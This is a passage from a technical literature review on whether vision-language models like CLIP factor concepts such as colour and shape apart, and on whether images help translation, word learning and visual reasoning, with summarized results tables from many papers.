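The first term is the information $x_2$ carries about the text, and the second is the information $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known. Abbasi and colleagues argue that $x_2$ must depend on the text, because otherwise the first term would be zero. But if $x_2$ depended on both the object and the attribute, $x_1$ would have less to add and the second term would shrink. They conclude that each part of the image embedding depends mostly on one part of the text.

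The four images show what is wrong with this argument. If each is equally likely and its caption gives both colour and shape, an image embedding can reveal at most 2 bits about the caption. In the separate code, the second coordinate reveals 1 bit (the shape) and the first adds 1 bit (the colour). In the rotated code, the second coordinate reveals 1.5 bits, because it identifies the red square and the blue circle but doesn't distinguish the other two images. The first coordinate then adds only 0.5 bits on average. The second term shrinks, as the argument predicts, but the first grows by the same amount, so the total is still 2 bits.

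This holds for any invertible mixing of coordinates, since inverting it recovers all the information. Maximizing mutual information therefore can't by itself force separation, and also requiring the coordinates to be independent isn't enough. For example, the first and third coordinates of the tetrahedral code are independent and together reveal 2 bits, but the third depends on both colour and shape.

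The conclusion could still be right for another reason. CLIP's loss depends on the directions of the vectors as well as the information they carry. If the text vectors were fixed and kept the factors on separate axes, image vectors that matched them closely would use the same axes. But CLIP trains both encoders at once, and its loss doesn't depend on which axes they use. Abbasi and colleagues found a correlation between text and image scores, which is consistent with transfer from text to images, transfer in the other direction, or better data improving both encoders.

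### What reliable generalization requires

Uselis and colleagues start by assuming a model that generalizes reliably, with classifiers that are right on every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. They then derive the form the model's embeddings must take.

For $k$ concepts with two values each, the theorem permits training sets of either $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations or $k+1$ combinations, the latter made up of one starting combination and those that differ from it in a single concept. If linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the standard loss generalize in this way, the embedding $z_c$ of each combination satisfies

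$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\perp(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

With two concepts, both rules mean training on three of the four images, and the theorem requires the four vectors to form a rectangle. They do in the separate and rotated codes, but not in the tetrahedral code. If a classifier learns colour from the tetrahedral codes of the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the red images and the blue one. The blue square then falls on the red side, even though the first coordinate alone would classify all four images correctly.

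The right angles come from the condition on probabilities. Changing a square into a circle must not change the probability the colour classifier assigns to red, so the direction for shape must be perpendicular to the direction that classifier uses, which points from blue to red.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse in the same setting, so linear, perpendicular factors are both necessary and sufficient for perfect generalization. Neither result gives the accuracy to expect from a model that only partly meets these conditions.

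They then measured released models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images with known factors, such as dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in colour, size, orientation and position. Before computing $R^2$, they kept only the part of each embedding that linear classifiers use to recognize these factors, and rescaled it so that a few strong directions could not dominate. The models scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. So a sum of concept vectors explains roughly half the variation in that part of the embedding, and a smaller share of the variation that the baseline leaves unexplained.

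The directions for different concepts were also close to perpendicular. Shifts between values of the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for shifts in different concepts. In an untrained encoder, the similarity across concepts was 0.32.

Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Accuracy on these unseen combinations correlated with factorization in all three datasets they plotted, and the correlation persisted when they changed the size of the training set.

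DINO models followed the same trend and had similar $R^2$ scores, so this degree of factorization doesn't require language. But the released models learned from different images, so this comparison could miss an effect of captions. A fairer test would compute $R^2$ for models trained on the same images, such as Liu and colleagues' matched CLIP and DINO encoders.

### Editing colour and shape inside a model

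A factor can have its own direction in an embedding without the model using that direction. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether models use such factors by editing their internal vectors. They fine-tuned several vision transformers to decide whether two objects in an image were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. They then searched the internal vectors for one part that held only colour and another that held only shape.

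Suppose an image shows a red circle and a blue circle, so the right answer is "different". The researchers run the model on a second image, take the part of an object's vector that is meant to hold colour, and copy it into the vectors of the first image so that the two circles' colours match. If that part holds only colour, the model should now answer "same".

In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, these edits worked for both colour and shape. They worked less well in the original DINO, in a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Training on text doesn't explain the difference, since neither DINOv2 nor DINO learns from text. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data may matter more than the training objective, but they did not vary the amount of data.

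They also fine-tuned the models on images in which each shape came in only two colours. Models in which colour and shape were easier to edit separately did better on the combinations missing from fine-tuning. This correlation is based on at most six models, one of them trained from scratch.

A further experiment is stronger evidence because it changed how separate the factors were. Lepori and colleagues trained models from scratch with an extra loss that pushed them to store shape in one half of a layer's vector and colour in the other. Another loss steered the models' attention, first within each object and then between objects. The models learned either to compare two objects or to do the harder task of deciding whether two pairs of objects had the same relation ("same" or "different").

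| Extra loss | Two objects, familiar combinations (%) | Two objects, new combinations (%) | Two pairs, familiar combinations (%) | Two pairs, new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Steer attention | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | Not reported | Not reported | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Separating colour from shape raised accuracy on new combinations by 10 points in the easier task. Steering attention raised it by 16 points without splitting the vector into separate halves. In the harder task, separation alone left the model close to chance, and it helped only when the model also learned to compare objects in stages. The separation loss also needs labels for colour and shape, so some of its benefit may come from the labels rather than from splitting the vector.

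### Using text to separate factors on purpose

Some methods use text to shape the coordinates directly. In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) started from the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts such as "red" or "triangular" and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Normally, people have to choose the concepts and label every training image with them, but Alukaev and colleagues used text descriptions instead.

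Their system has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of yes-or-no values and predicts the class from that list. An extra loss penalizes differences between the two lists, so the image network learns values that can also be inferred from the description. In the text network, concepts compete for words, which discourages two concepts from using the same word. After training, the image network works without text.

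The researchers tested it on artificial shapes, photographs of birds and chest X-rays. F1 measures classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Disentanglement, shapes | Disentanglement, birds | Disentanglement, X-rays | F1, shapes | F1, birds | F1, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Concept labels | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
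| Descriptions | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Descriptions clearly improved disentanglement for the shapes but reduced accuracy somewhat. The gains on real images were much smaller. For X-rays, the prediction error in DCI was 1.00 for every model, which suggests that a linear predictor could recover almost nothing about the annotated abnormalities, so there was little to separate.

The descriptions of shapes and birds were also artificial. Alukaev and colleagues generated them from the same attributes that the DCI scores test, with sentences such as "this bird has dagger beak shape", so the model was given the factors in the text.

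The model trained on concept labels scored lowest for the shapes, even though it learned to give each attribute its own output. The metric may be partly responsible. Every shape is red, green or blue, so a linear model can predict "red" from the absence of green and blue, which spreads importance over several coordinates. This is an example of the problem Almudévar and Ortega raised about scores that assume independent factors.

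Alukaev and colleagues also tested the parts of their method one at a time on the shapes. Switching from continuous to yes-or-no values raised disentanglement by 0.14. Making concepts compete for words lowered it by 0.07, and penalizing similar text concepts lowered it by 0.01, although both were meant to help. Most of the benefit seems to come from the yes-or-no values, which don't require text. But the researchers report that an image model with yes-or-no values and no text was less disentangled than an ordinary classifier, so the yes-or-no values and the text may work only in combination.

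They replaced only 10% of the descriptions with random ones, whereas a scrambled control would have to replace all of them. Disentanglement fell from 0.78 to 0.75, which shows that the method tolerates some noise.

One experiment measured robustness and disentanglement together. The researchers wrote the class number in the corner of every training image as a shortcut, then removed it for the test. The model trained with descriptions had a higher F1 than the ordinary classifier by 0.04 on shapes, 0.01 on birds and 0.02 on X-rays, and its disentanglement was higher by 0.01 to 0.02. Without the shortcut, the ordinary classifier had done better on shapes and birds, so the descriptions protected the model somewhat. The differences in disentanglement are too small to explain much of that protection.

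In *Retrieval-based Disentangled Representation Learning with Natural Language Supervision*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) give each image a vector with 29,522 coordinates, one for each item in a text model's vocabulary, and keep only the largest values. A photograph of a kitten should have high values for "cat", "kitten" and "furry".

To train the system on 15 million captioned images, they used a contrastive loss with an unusual extra term. In this term, the similarity of an image $p$ and a caption $q$ is just the sum of the image's values for the caption's words:

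$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\sum_{i\in T(q)}V(p)_i$$

Here $T(q)$ is the set of words in the caption and $V(p)_i$ is the image's value for word $i$. Unlike CLIP's loss, this term favours particular axes. The words alone determine the caption's vector, so rotating the image vectors would change the loss.

The system reached 38.7% on ImageNet, compared with 32.8% for a CLIP model trained on the same kind of data. In shorter training runs, removing the extra term lowered accuracy from 29.3% to 26.4%. Removing a rule that gives unused words some training lowered it further, to 25.2%. People found the highest-valued words a satisfactory description of an image in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for BLIP captions.

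These results measure retrieval, classification and readability, but Zhou and colleagues did not compute DCI on known factors. Words are also not independent factors. "Cat", "kitten" and "furry" vary together, so the representation spreads one animal over many coordinates and would score poorly on completeness. The overlap is useful for search. When the researchers used only the words in a caption to find its image in COCO, the right image came first 11.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the text encoder could add related words.

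### Matching attributes to objects

Most of these measurements use images of a single object. With two objects, a model also has to represent which attribute belongs to which object, and linear factorization can make this harder. If an embedding were simply a sum of concept vectors, a red square next to a blue circle would have the embedding "red" + "square" + "blue" + "circle". A blue square next to a red circle would have the same embedding, so the model could not distinguish the two scenes.

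CLIP often behaves as if this were true. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP could match images of two objects to the right caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. On three sets of artificial images, its accuracy was between 50% and 56%, where chance is 50%.

Both embeddings contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the attribute of a given object, such as the colour of the cube, and tested them on object-attribute pairings absent from training. Accuracy was between 95% and 99% from image embeddings and at least 99% from text embeddings. Chance is 12% or 25%, but this is a lenient comparison, because classifiers still reached 66% from images and 85% from text when the researchers had trained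 the encoders to ignore which attribute went with which object.

The problem is how the two modalities are matched. The directions that identify an object's attribute in the text embedding mostly differ from those in the image embedding, with a similarity of 0.20 or less. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and learned a single linear map for the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to 94–97%. On SugarCrepe, a test with real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%.

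CLIP's training does little to align these directions. If no other caption in the batch mentions a red square and a blue circle, a model can find the right caption from the words "red," "square," "blue" and "circle" alone. This weakens the idea that captions pass their structure on to image representations. CLIP's text encoder records which attributes belong to which objects almost perfectly, and so does its image encoder for simple scenes, but the two encoders represent this information differently after contrastive training. Accuracy from the image embeddings also falls from about 90% for scenes with two objects to about 60% for scenes with many.

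### Concepts that point to the wrong place

Explanations based on CLIP-like models can also mix concepts up. When a user asks which part of a photograph supports a concept such as a bird's beak, the highlighted region should cover the beak and differ from the region for the wings. Li, Ma and Peng (2024), in *DEAL*, found that explanations for such fine-grained concepts were entangled and often in the wrong place. They trained models to give distinct, well-placed explanations without human annotations. They report that this also made the models rely less on spurious correlations and improved their accuracy, which fits the claim that better separation can protect against shortcuts. But the training changed both where the explanations pointed and how distinct they were, so either change could be responsible.

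The results look better for a more recent method, *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), which translates CLIP's embeddings into scores for named concepts. On photographs of indigo buntings, the map for "a blue-gray body" pointed to the bird with 96.7% accuracy, while the map for "a red face", which these birds don't have, hardly matched the bird's location. But this test compares a concept that is present with one that is absent, so a map that highlighted the whole bird for every true concept would pass, even if it did not separate the body from the beak.

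### Separated factors that still fail to combine

Even a perfectly separated code may not be enough. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave networks the horizontal and vertical position of a blurred spot as two separate inputs and trained them to draw the spot. The training data left out every spot in the central region of the image, so the networks saw each horizontal and each vertical position, but not the central combinations.

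When asked for a spot in the centre, the networks usually drew several spots in the wrong places. Liang and colleagues found that these pictures were roughly blends of memorized ones, some with the right horizontal position and some with the right vertical position. They tried several ways of encoding the two positions, but none solved the problem. They also traced the signal through the networks and found that later layers gradually mixed the two inputs back together.

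This is consistent with Uselis and colleagues' proof that linear, perpendicular factors are sufficient. The proof assumes that the embeddings of unseen combinations are already factorized and that only a linear classifier follows them. Liang's networks have several nonlinear layers after the separated code, which learned only from the combinations in the training data. A system that feeds CLIP's embeddings into a large language model is closer to Liang's networks.

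Liang and colleagues did get the networks to generalize by making them turn each position into a pattern in the image before combining the two patterns. They did this either by changing the architecture and the loss or by choosing special training images. With this constraint, the networks needed little data to draw spots in the missing region. The experiment tests drawing rather than recognition, and its images are far simpler than photographs, but its networks start with factors that are better separated than any caption-trained encoder has been shown to make them.

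## Adding images to language learning and reasoning

A model can use images while it learns what words mean, or it can draw images or zoom into them while it works on a problem. Much of the evidence on the first use comes from translation, where researchers can easily hide the picture or swap it for another.

### Translating a sentence with its picture

In multimodal machine translation, a model receives a photograph and a sentence about it, and translates the sentence. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "He is holding a bat". Chinese has different words for a baseball bat and the animal, and the photograph shows which one is meant. Many experiments use Multi30K, a set of about 30,000 short English image descriptions with translations into German, French and Czech. These experiments score translations with METEOR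 or BLEU, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

Photographs added little to early translation systems. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment by Desmond Elliott in which models translated about as well with unrelated photographs as with the correct ones. Caglayan and colleagues suspected that the sentences in the Multi30K dataset were so simple that photographs added nothing. To test this, they hid some of the words from the models in both training and testing.

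With whole sentences, their French system scored 70.6 METEOR without photographs and at most 70.9 with them, not a significant difference. Hiding the colour words made the gain significant, though still small (68.4 vs. 69.0). In sentences with a hidden colour word, the best models with photographs chose the right colour 44.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the text-only model. The gain was much larger when they hid the nouns for visible things, about a quarter of all words. The text-only model then scored 50.5 and the best model with photographs 54.7. With the wrong photographs, that model's score fell to 45.0, below the text-only model's.

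Another experiment kept only the first few words of each sentence:

| Words kept | Right photographs | No photographs | Wrong photographs in testing only | Wrong photographs in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| First 6 | 42.2 | 39.6 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| First 12 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The last column is a scrambled control. With four words, the entire 3.7-point gain disappeared in this control, so the gain came from what the photographs showed. *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports a similar pattern for systems that start translating before a sentence is complete. Unrelated photographs did a lot of harm when the system had read only a few words, but hardly any when it had read the whole sentence.

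Caglayan and colleagues suggest that photographs could make translation more robust to errors in the text. In one example, the English sentence misspelled "son". A model trained on whole sentences mistranslated it, but a model trained on sentences with hidden nouns used the photograph and produced the French word for "child". However, the second model's input had a marker where the word was missing. A real spelling mistake has no such marker, so the example doesn't show that a model could detect when to rely on the photograph over the text.

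### Random noise in place of photographs

In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) investigated why systems with photographs still scored slightly higher on whole sentences. They built a model that controls how much of the photograph it uses:

$$H = H_{\text{text}} + \Lambda\, v$$

$H_{\text{text}}$ represents the sentence and $v$ the photograph, and $\Lambda$ contains learned weights between 0 and 1. If the weights are zero, the translation depends on the words alone. After training, the average weight was below $10^{-14}$ on every test set, so the photographs had almost no effect on the model's translations. Yet it outscored the text-only model on the main German test, with 41.96 BLEU against 41.02.

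When they replaced the photographs with random numbers and retrained the model, it scored 41.53, keeping about 54% of the gain. A second design did slightly better with random numbers than with photographs (41.53 vs. 41.45). Across 18 comparisons, covering three designs, three test sets and two languages, the text-only model lost 14 times to models trained with photographs and 13 times to models trained with random numbers.

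Wu and colleagues conclude that the photographs acted as regularization. The model relied on them early in training, and this disturbance made it harder to overfit a small dataset. Tuning weight decay, which penalizes large weights, improved the text-only model by a similar amount. Shrinking that model from 49.1 million to 2.6 million parameters raised its score from 38.33 to 41.02, a gain almost three times as large as the one from the photographs. Comparing a small model with photographs to a large one without them would therefore greatly overstate the value of the photographs.

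The control gave a different result when they hid about 45% of the words. The text-only model scored 11.39, the model with random numbers 11.40 and the model with photographs 14.79. Replacing the photographs with random numbers removed almost all of the gain, which agrees with Caglayan and colleagues' results.

One of the test sets also measures robustness to distribution shift, because its 461 sentences come from outside Multi30K's usual source and contain ambiguous verbs. Photographs gave no consistent benefit on this set, although they should be useful there. For German, the text-only model scored 29.88, and five systems with photographs scored between 29.02 and 30.01. For French, the text-only model scored 44.52, and the five systems scored between 43.71 and 45.16.

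Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled out regularization by having one trained model, Qwen3.5-9B, translate 344 English sentences into Chinese with and without the image. The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the image. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the image was needed and scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality.

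| Type of sentence | Example | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | "The speed limit is 30." | 89.19 | 89.51 |
| The rest of the sentence resolves the ambiguity | "He sat on the bank of the river." | 87.31 | 87.45 |
| Only the image resolves the ambiguity | "He is holding a bat." | 82.79 | 86.85 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the third type. For "The dummies need to be cleaned", the model wrote about mannequins when given only the text and about babies' pacifiers when given the image. The third type makes up 47% of this test set because the researchers sought out such sentences, so the average gain would be smaller on ordinary captions. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict from the text alone whether the image was needed. Using images for 46% of the sentences kept about 84% of the gain.

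### Images and the meanings of words

Translation systems receive a picture with each sentence. A more ambitious idea is that training with pictures improves a model's understanding of words, and that this improvement remains when the model later works with text alone.

One obstacle is that most text has no pictures. In *Vokenization* (2020), Tan and Bansal trained a system on captioned images to choose a relevant picture for each word in its context. They used it to match pictures to the words in large text collections, such as English Wikipedia, and gave a language model these pictures as extra supervision. The system chooses each picture based only on the text, so the picture adds no new facts about that sentence. It can only pass on what the system learned from captioned images, for example that two words tend to describe similar scenes.

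*Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) compared models trained on images and text with similar models trained on text alone. Images sometimes helped, but the margins were too small to show a general benefit for language. The paper suggests that part of the problem may be the training data, which often comes from narrow domains.

Images seem more useful when there is little text. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that images helped models learn some aspects of word meaning from less data. With a reasonably large amount of text, models without images caught up or did better. Even with little text, images helped mainly when the model had limited access to distributional information (which words tend to occur together). Models that matched images to single words did well, but current training methods did not easily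 combine visual information about a word's meaning with information about how people use the word in sentences.

*Language with Vision* (2022) reports more encouraging results for small datasets. It trained ordinary word vectors on two small text collections, then adjusted them using a method that had learned from images. The adjusted vectors matched human judgments of word similarity significantly better. But if that method learned from a separate set of captioned images, some of the improvement could come from the captions.

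The BabyLM challenges invite researchers to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters, at most 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first challenge had a track that allowed data other than language, and its entries tended to do worse than those in a track restricted to a small set of text. The teams used different methods, however, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra data.

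The second challenge added a multimodal track. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) explains that teams could use unlimited images but at most 100 million words, and that the organizers tested the models on both language-only and multimodal tasks. No entry beat the organizers' baselines, according to *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025), so the third challenge repeated the track. Because those baselines had also learned from images, the result shows that the teams failed to improve on existing ways of combining images and text, but it is little evidence about whether images help. The fourth challenge's main new feature is a multilingual track, as *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces.

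None of these findings measures disentanglement. The low-data study reports that models trained with images learned "qualitatively different representations", but different representations aren't necessarily better separated. Better word similarity scores don't show separation either, since rotating the vectors leaves those scores unchanged. A direct test could involve training two language models on the same text, one with images, and comparing how well their representations of phrases such as "red circle" and "blue square" factor linearly. It would also need a third model trained with shuffled images.

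### Drawing as a reasoning step

The systems from Menon's and Chen's teams, described in the introduction, write code that draws a picture, while other models generate pictures directly. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a process in which a model writes a hypothesis, creates an image to test it, and then writes about what the image shows.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, trained a model called Anole-7B to do this. Anole represents an image as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, so it can predict image codes in the same way as words. If $x$ is the problem, $z_i$ the text of step $i$ and $v_i$ the picture drawn after it, the model generates the next piece of text from everything so far:

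$$z_{i+1}\sim P(z_{i+1}\mid x, z_1, v_1,\dots,z_i,v_i)$$

Ordinary training treats all wrong codes alike, so if the right code is blue, a slightly darker blue counts as much as bright red. Li and colleagues added a loss that multiplies the probability of each code by that code's visual distance from the right one. A 10% probability then adds 0.01 to the loss if the distance is 0.1, but 0.5 if the distance is 5.

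They tested the model on three puzzles set on a grid. Each gives a picture and a list of moves, and asks for the result. In the maze, the model has to say where the moves lead. In the printer task, an agent may pick up a printer and put it on a table. In FrozenLake, the agent may fall into a hole in the ice. The table shows accuracy after different kinds of training:

| Method | Maze (%) | Printer (%) | FrozenLake (%) |
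|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Text reasoning, with the layout written out | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
| Text reasoning, without the layout | 70.2 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Pictures shown in training, but not drawn | 86.8 | 84.1 | 64.6 |
| Pictures drawn at each step | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |

Text reasoning did best on two of the three puzzles. It failed on FrozenLake, where 91% of its errors came from writing down the wrong positions for the holes. As the grid grew from 3-by-3 to 6-by-6, accuracy fell from 94% to 39% with text reasoning but stayed above 83% with drawing. Li and colleagues describe this as robustness. Their data covers all these grid sizes, so the result shows that drawing works better for complicated scenes, but not that it works better for scenes unlike those in training.

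Without the extra loss, the pictures contained more errors, and accuracy fell to 74.7% in the maze and 72.6% on FrozenLake. GPT-4o, which had no training on these puzzles, improved from 46.6% on FrozenLake with text reasoning to 80.2% when it also received Anole's pictures. However, a picture of the last step can show the agent standing on the ice or in a hole. GPT-4o may have read the answer from that picture, in which case Anole did the reasoning.

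Later work disagrees about which problems benefit from pictures. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) argues that mazes can be solved well enough without them, as the 97.9% for text reasoning also suggests. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) proposes a "visual superiority hypothesis" that pictures work better than words for some tasks, particularly those about the physical world, because words describe them poorly or the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

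*MentisOculi* (2026) tested this idea on five kinds of puzzle that people find easy to solve visually but hard to put into words. No method of adding pictures reliably beat text-only reasoning. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) kept each model fixed and compared its answers with and without a generated picture. The two models that could read and generate images improved on different tasks, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

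The way researchers prepare training examples also makes it hard to know what the pictures contribute. In *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), a separate model receives the question, the right answer and the existing pictures, and writes text that connects them as though it were drawing the pictures while thinking. It must not mention that the pictures were supplied or reveal the answer early. A model trained on these examples learns to produce a convincing sequence of words and pictures, but it learns from reasoning that the other model wrote after seeing the answer.

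### Removing or swapping the pictures

Researchers can test whether a model uses its pictures by changing one mid-reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *VBVR-Pro* on 300 visual tasks, such as mazes, rotations and Sudoku. The model must produce its solution as a picture, which a program scores from 0 to 1.

The first experiment compared three ways of training two models, ThinkMorph and SenseNova-U1. One version learned from reasoning text and several intermediate pictures, one had only a single picture, and one had meaningless placeholders instead of the text, as a scrambled control for the words. Tasks are called familiar if the models trained on that kind of task, and new otherwise.

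| Training examples | ThinkMorph, familiar tasks | ThinkMorph, new tasks | SenseNova-U1, familiar tasks | SenseNova-U1, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and several pictures | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.811 | 0.464 |
| Text and one picture | 0.382 | 0.316 | 0.643 | 0.412 |
| Placeholders and several pictures | 0.399 | 0.348 | 0.821 | 0.436 |

Intermediate pictures helped both models, while the meaning of the text hardly mattered. For SenseNova-U1, the pictures added 0.168 on familiar tasks but only 0.052 on new ones, so the drop from familiar to new tasks grew from 0.231 to 0.347. The drop may also partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks.

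Xu and colleagues then altered the trained SenseNova-U1's intermediate text and pictures as it reasoned. Its overall score fell from 0.638 to 0.533 when they removed the text and to 0.530 when they made the text contradict the correct steps. It fell to 0.190 when they covered the intermediate picture in noise and to 0.099 when they removed it. They conclude that the pictures matter more to the reasoning than the words.

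The model clearly depends on its pictures, but 0.099 overstates how much information they add. The version trained with a single picture scored 0.527, so most tasks the model can solve don't strictly require intermediate pictures. Much of the drop probably occurs because the model always had them in training and can't continue without them. Xu and colleagues report that replacing a picture can predictably redirect the answer. This is better evidence that the model uses its pictures, since a model that was only disrupted by the change would fail without following the replacement.

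In another kind of visual reasoning, a model doesn't draw anything but zooms into parts of the original image. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six such models. Whenever a model asked to see a region, they gave it a region of the same shape from somewhere else in the image. They also measured how each region changed the model's confidence. If $g$ is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one, the contribution of a region's content is

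$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{requested}}-g_{\text{before}})-(g_{\text{random}}-g_{\text{before}})$$

VEG stands for visual evidence gain. The second bracket removes any effect of zooming that doesn't depend on what the model sees. These are the results for three models on V*, a test of small details in large images:

| Measure | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without zooming (%) | 83.3 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
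| Accuracy with zooming (%) | 83.3 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy with random regions (%) | 83.8 | 23.6 | 30.4 |
| Change in $g$, requested region | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Change in $g$, random region | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |

When DeepEyes was given random regions, 87% of the rise in its confidence remained and its accuracy didn't change. Zooming therefore made this model more confident largely regardless of what the region contained. For Qwen3-VL-8B, almost none of the rise remained, so the content of the region mattered. But this model often zoomed in unnecessarily. In 64% of cases it already strongly favoured the right answer, and the region added almost nothing.

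The collapse of Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B has two causes. In their reasoning, they often wrote that the region was not the one they had requested, and they kept requesting regions until they reached the limit, which happened in 85% and 59% of cases, respectively. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy recovered only partly. The remaining loss suggests that the models needed the evidence in the correct regions, though the wrong regions may also have misled them. DeepEyes withstood the wrong regions only because it ignored regions in general, which complicates the idea of robustness. Caglayan and colleagues' translation models were likewise most vulnerable to wrong photographs when they had learned to use the correct ones.

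Results also differ between systems in other experiments. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) reproduces results by Yang, Zhu and Huang, who removed the intermediate images from several models. This often changed accuracy little and sometimes raised it, so part of the benefit of such training may come from better reasoning in words. By contrast, *TVI-CoT* (2026) reports that replacing the regions its model chose with random ones lowered performance by 13.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and by 7.9% on MathVista, a mathematics test.

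If pictures mainly improve the reasoning in words, a model might need them only in training. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, trained a teacher model on reasoning with intermediate pictures. They then trained a student model to write the same reasoning without those pictures and to match the teacher's probabilities for each word. On four kinds of puzzle, the original model averaged 57.6%, the teacher 61.2% and the student 75.5%.

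The teacher had learned to reason with pictures but was tested without them, so its low score doesn't show that pictures do harm. The student also learned directly from the written reasoning, so we can't tell from these scores how much the teacher's pictures contributed to its performance. Yang and colleagues do have separate evidence of interference. Inserting pictures made it harder for a model to predict the correct reasoning text, and the effect grew as the reasoning went on. Adding an uninformative gray background made the interference worse.

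### Pictures against word-overlap shortcuts

A more direct test of robustness uses pictures to prevent a shortcut in language. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or is neutral. Models often assume that a hypothesis follows if it repeats the premise's words. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines word overlap as

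$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|h\cap p|}{|h|}$$

where $h$ and $p$ are the words of the hypothesis and the premise. Take the premise "The girl who greets the dog laughs." Both "The girl laughs" and "The dog laughs" have an overlap of 1, but only the first follows. The second is more tempting because its words appear next to each other in the premise.

Early attempts to add pictures to this task achieved little. *Visually Grounded Generation of Entailments from Premises* (2019) concluded that the models of the time did not use images effectively, and noted that people had written the hypotheses in a standard dataset without seeing any images. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, instead used an image generator to turn the premise into a picture. GPT-4o then judged the hypothesis from the picture without reading the premise, so it couldn't rely on how many of the premise's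 words the hypothesis repeated.

They tested this on 200 pairs of sentences like those about the girl and the dog. GPT-4o was right 85.0% of the time with pictures from DALL-E 3 and 74.0% with pictures from Stable Diffusion, an older generator. RoBERTa, a text model trained for this task, scored 65.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A third method, which used a model similar to CLIP to measure how well the picture matched the hypothesis, scored only 56.0%. This method seems to have had the same trouble matching attributes to objects that Koishigarina and colleagues found in CLIP.

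The 19.5-point advantage over RoBERTa does not isolate the effect of pictures, because GPT-4o is a much more capable model and had no special training on this task. It might have avoided the shortcut just as well by reading the premise instead. Ignatev and colleagues did not report that comparison for these pairs, but they did for SNLI, a standard dataset. Its "hard" part leaves out hypotheses whose wording gives away the answer, such as by including the word "not".

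| Method | SNLI, easy (%) | SNLI, hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text | 98.9 | 83.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o, text | 96.3 | 85.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o, DALL-E 3 picture | 90.6 | 74.7 | 15.9 |
| Similarity of picture and hypothesis | 70.3 | 69.1 | 1.2 |

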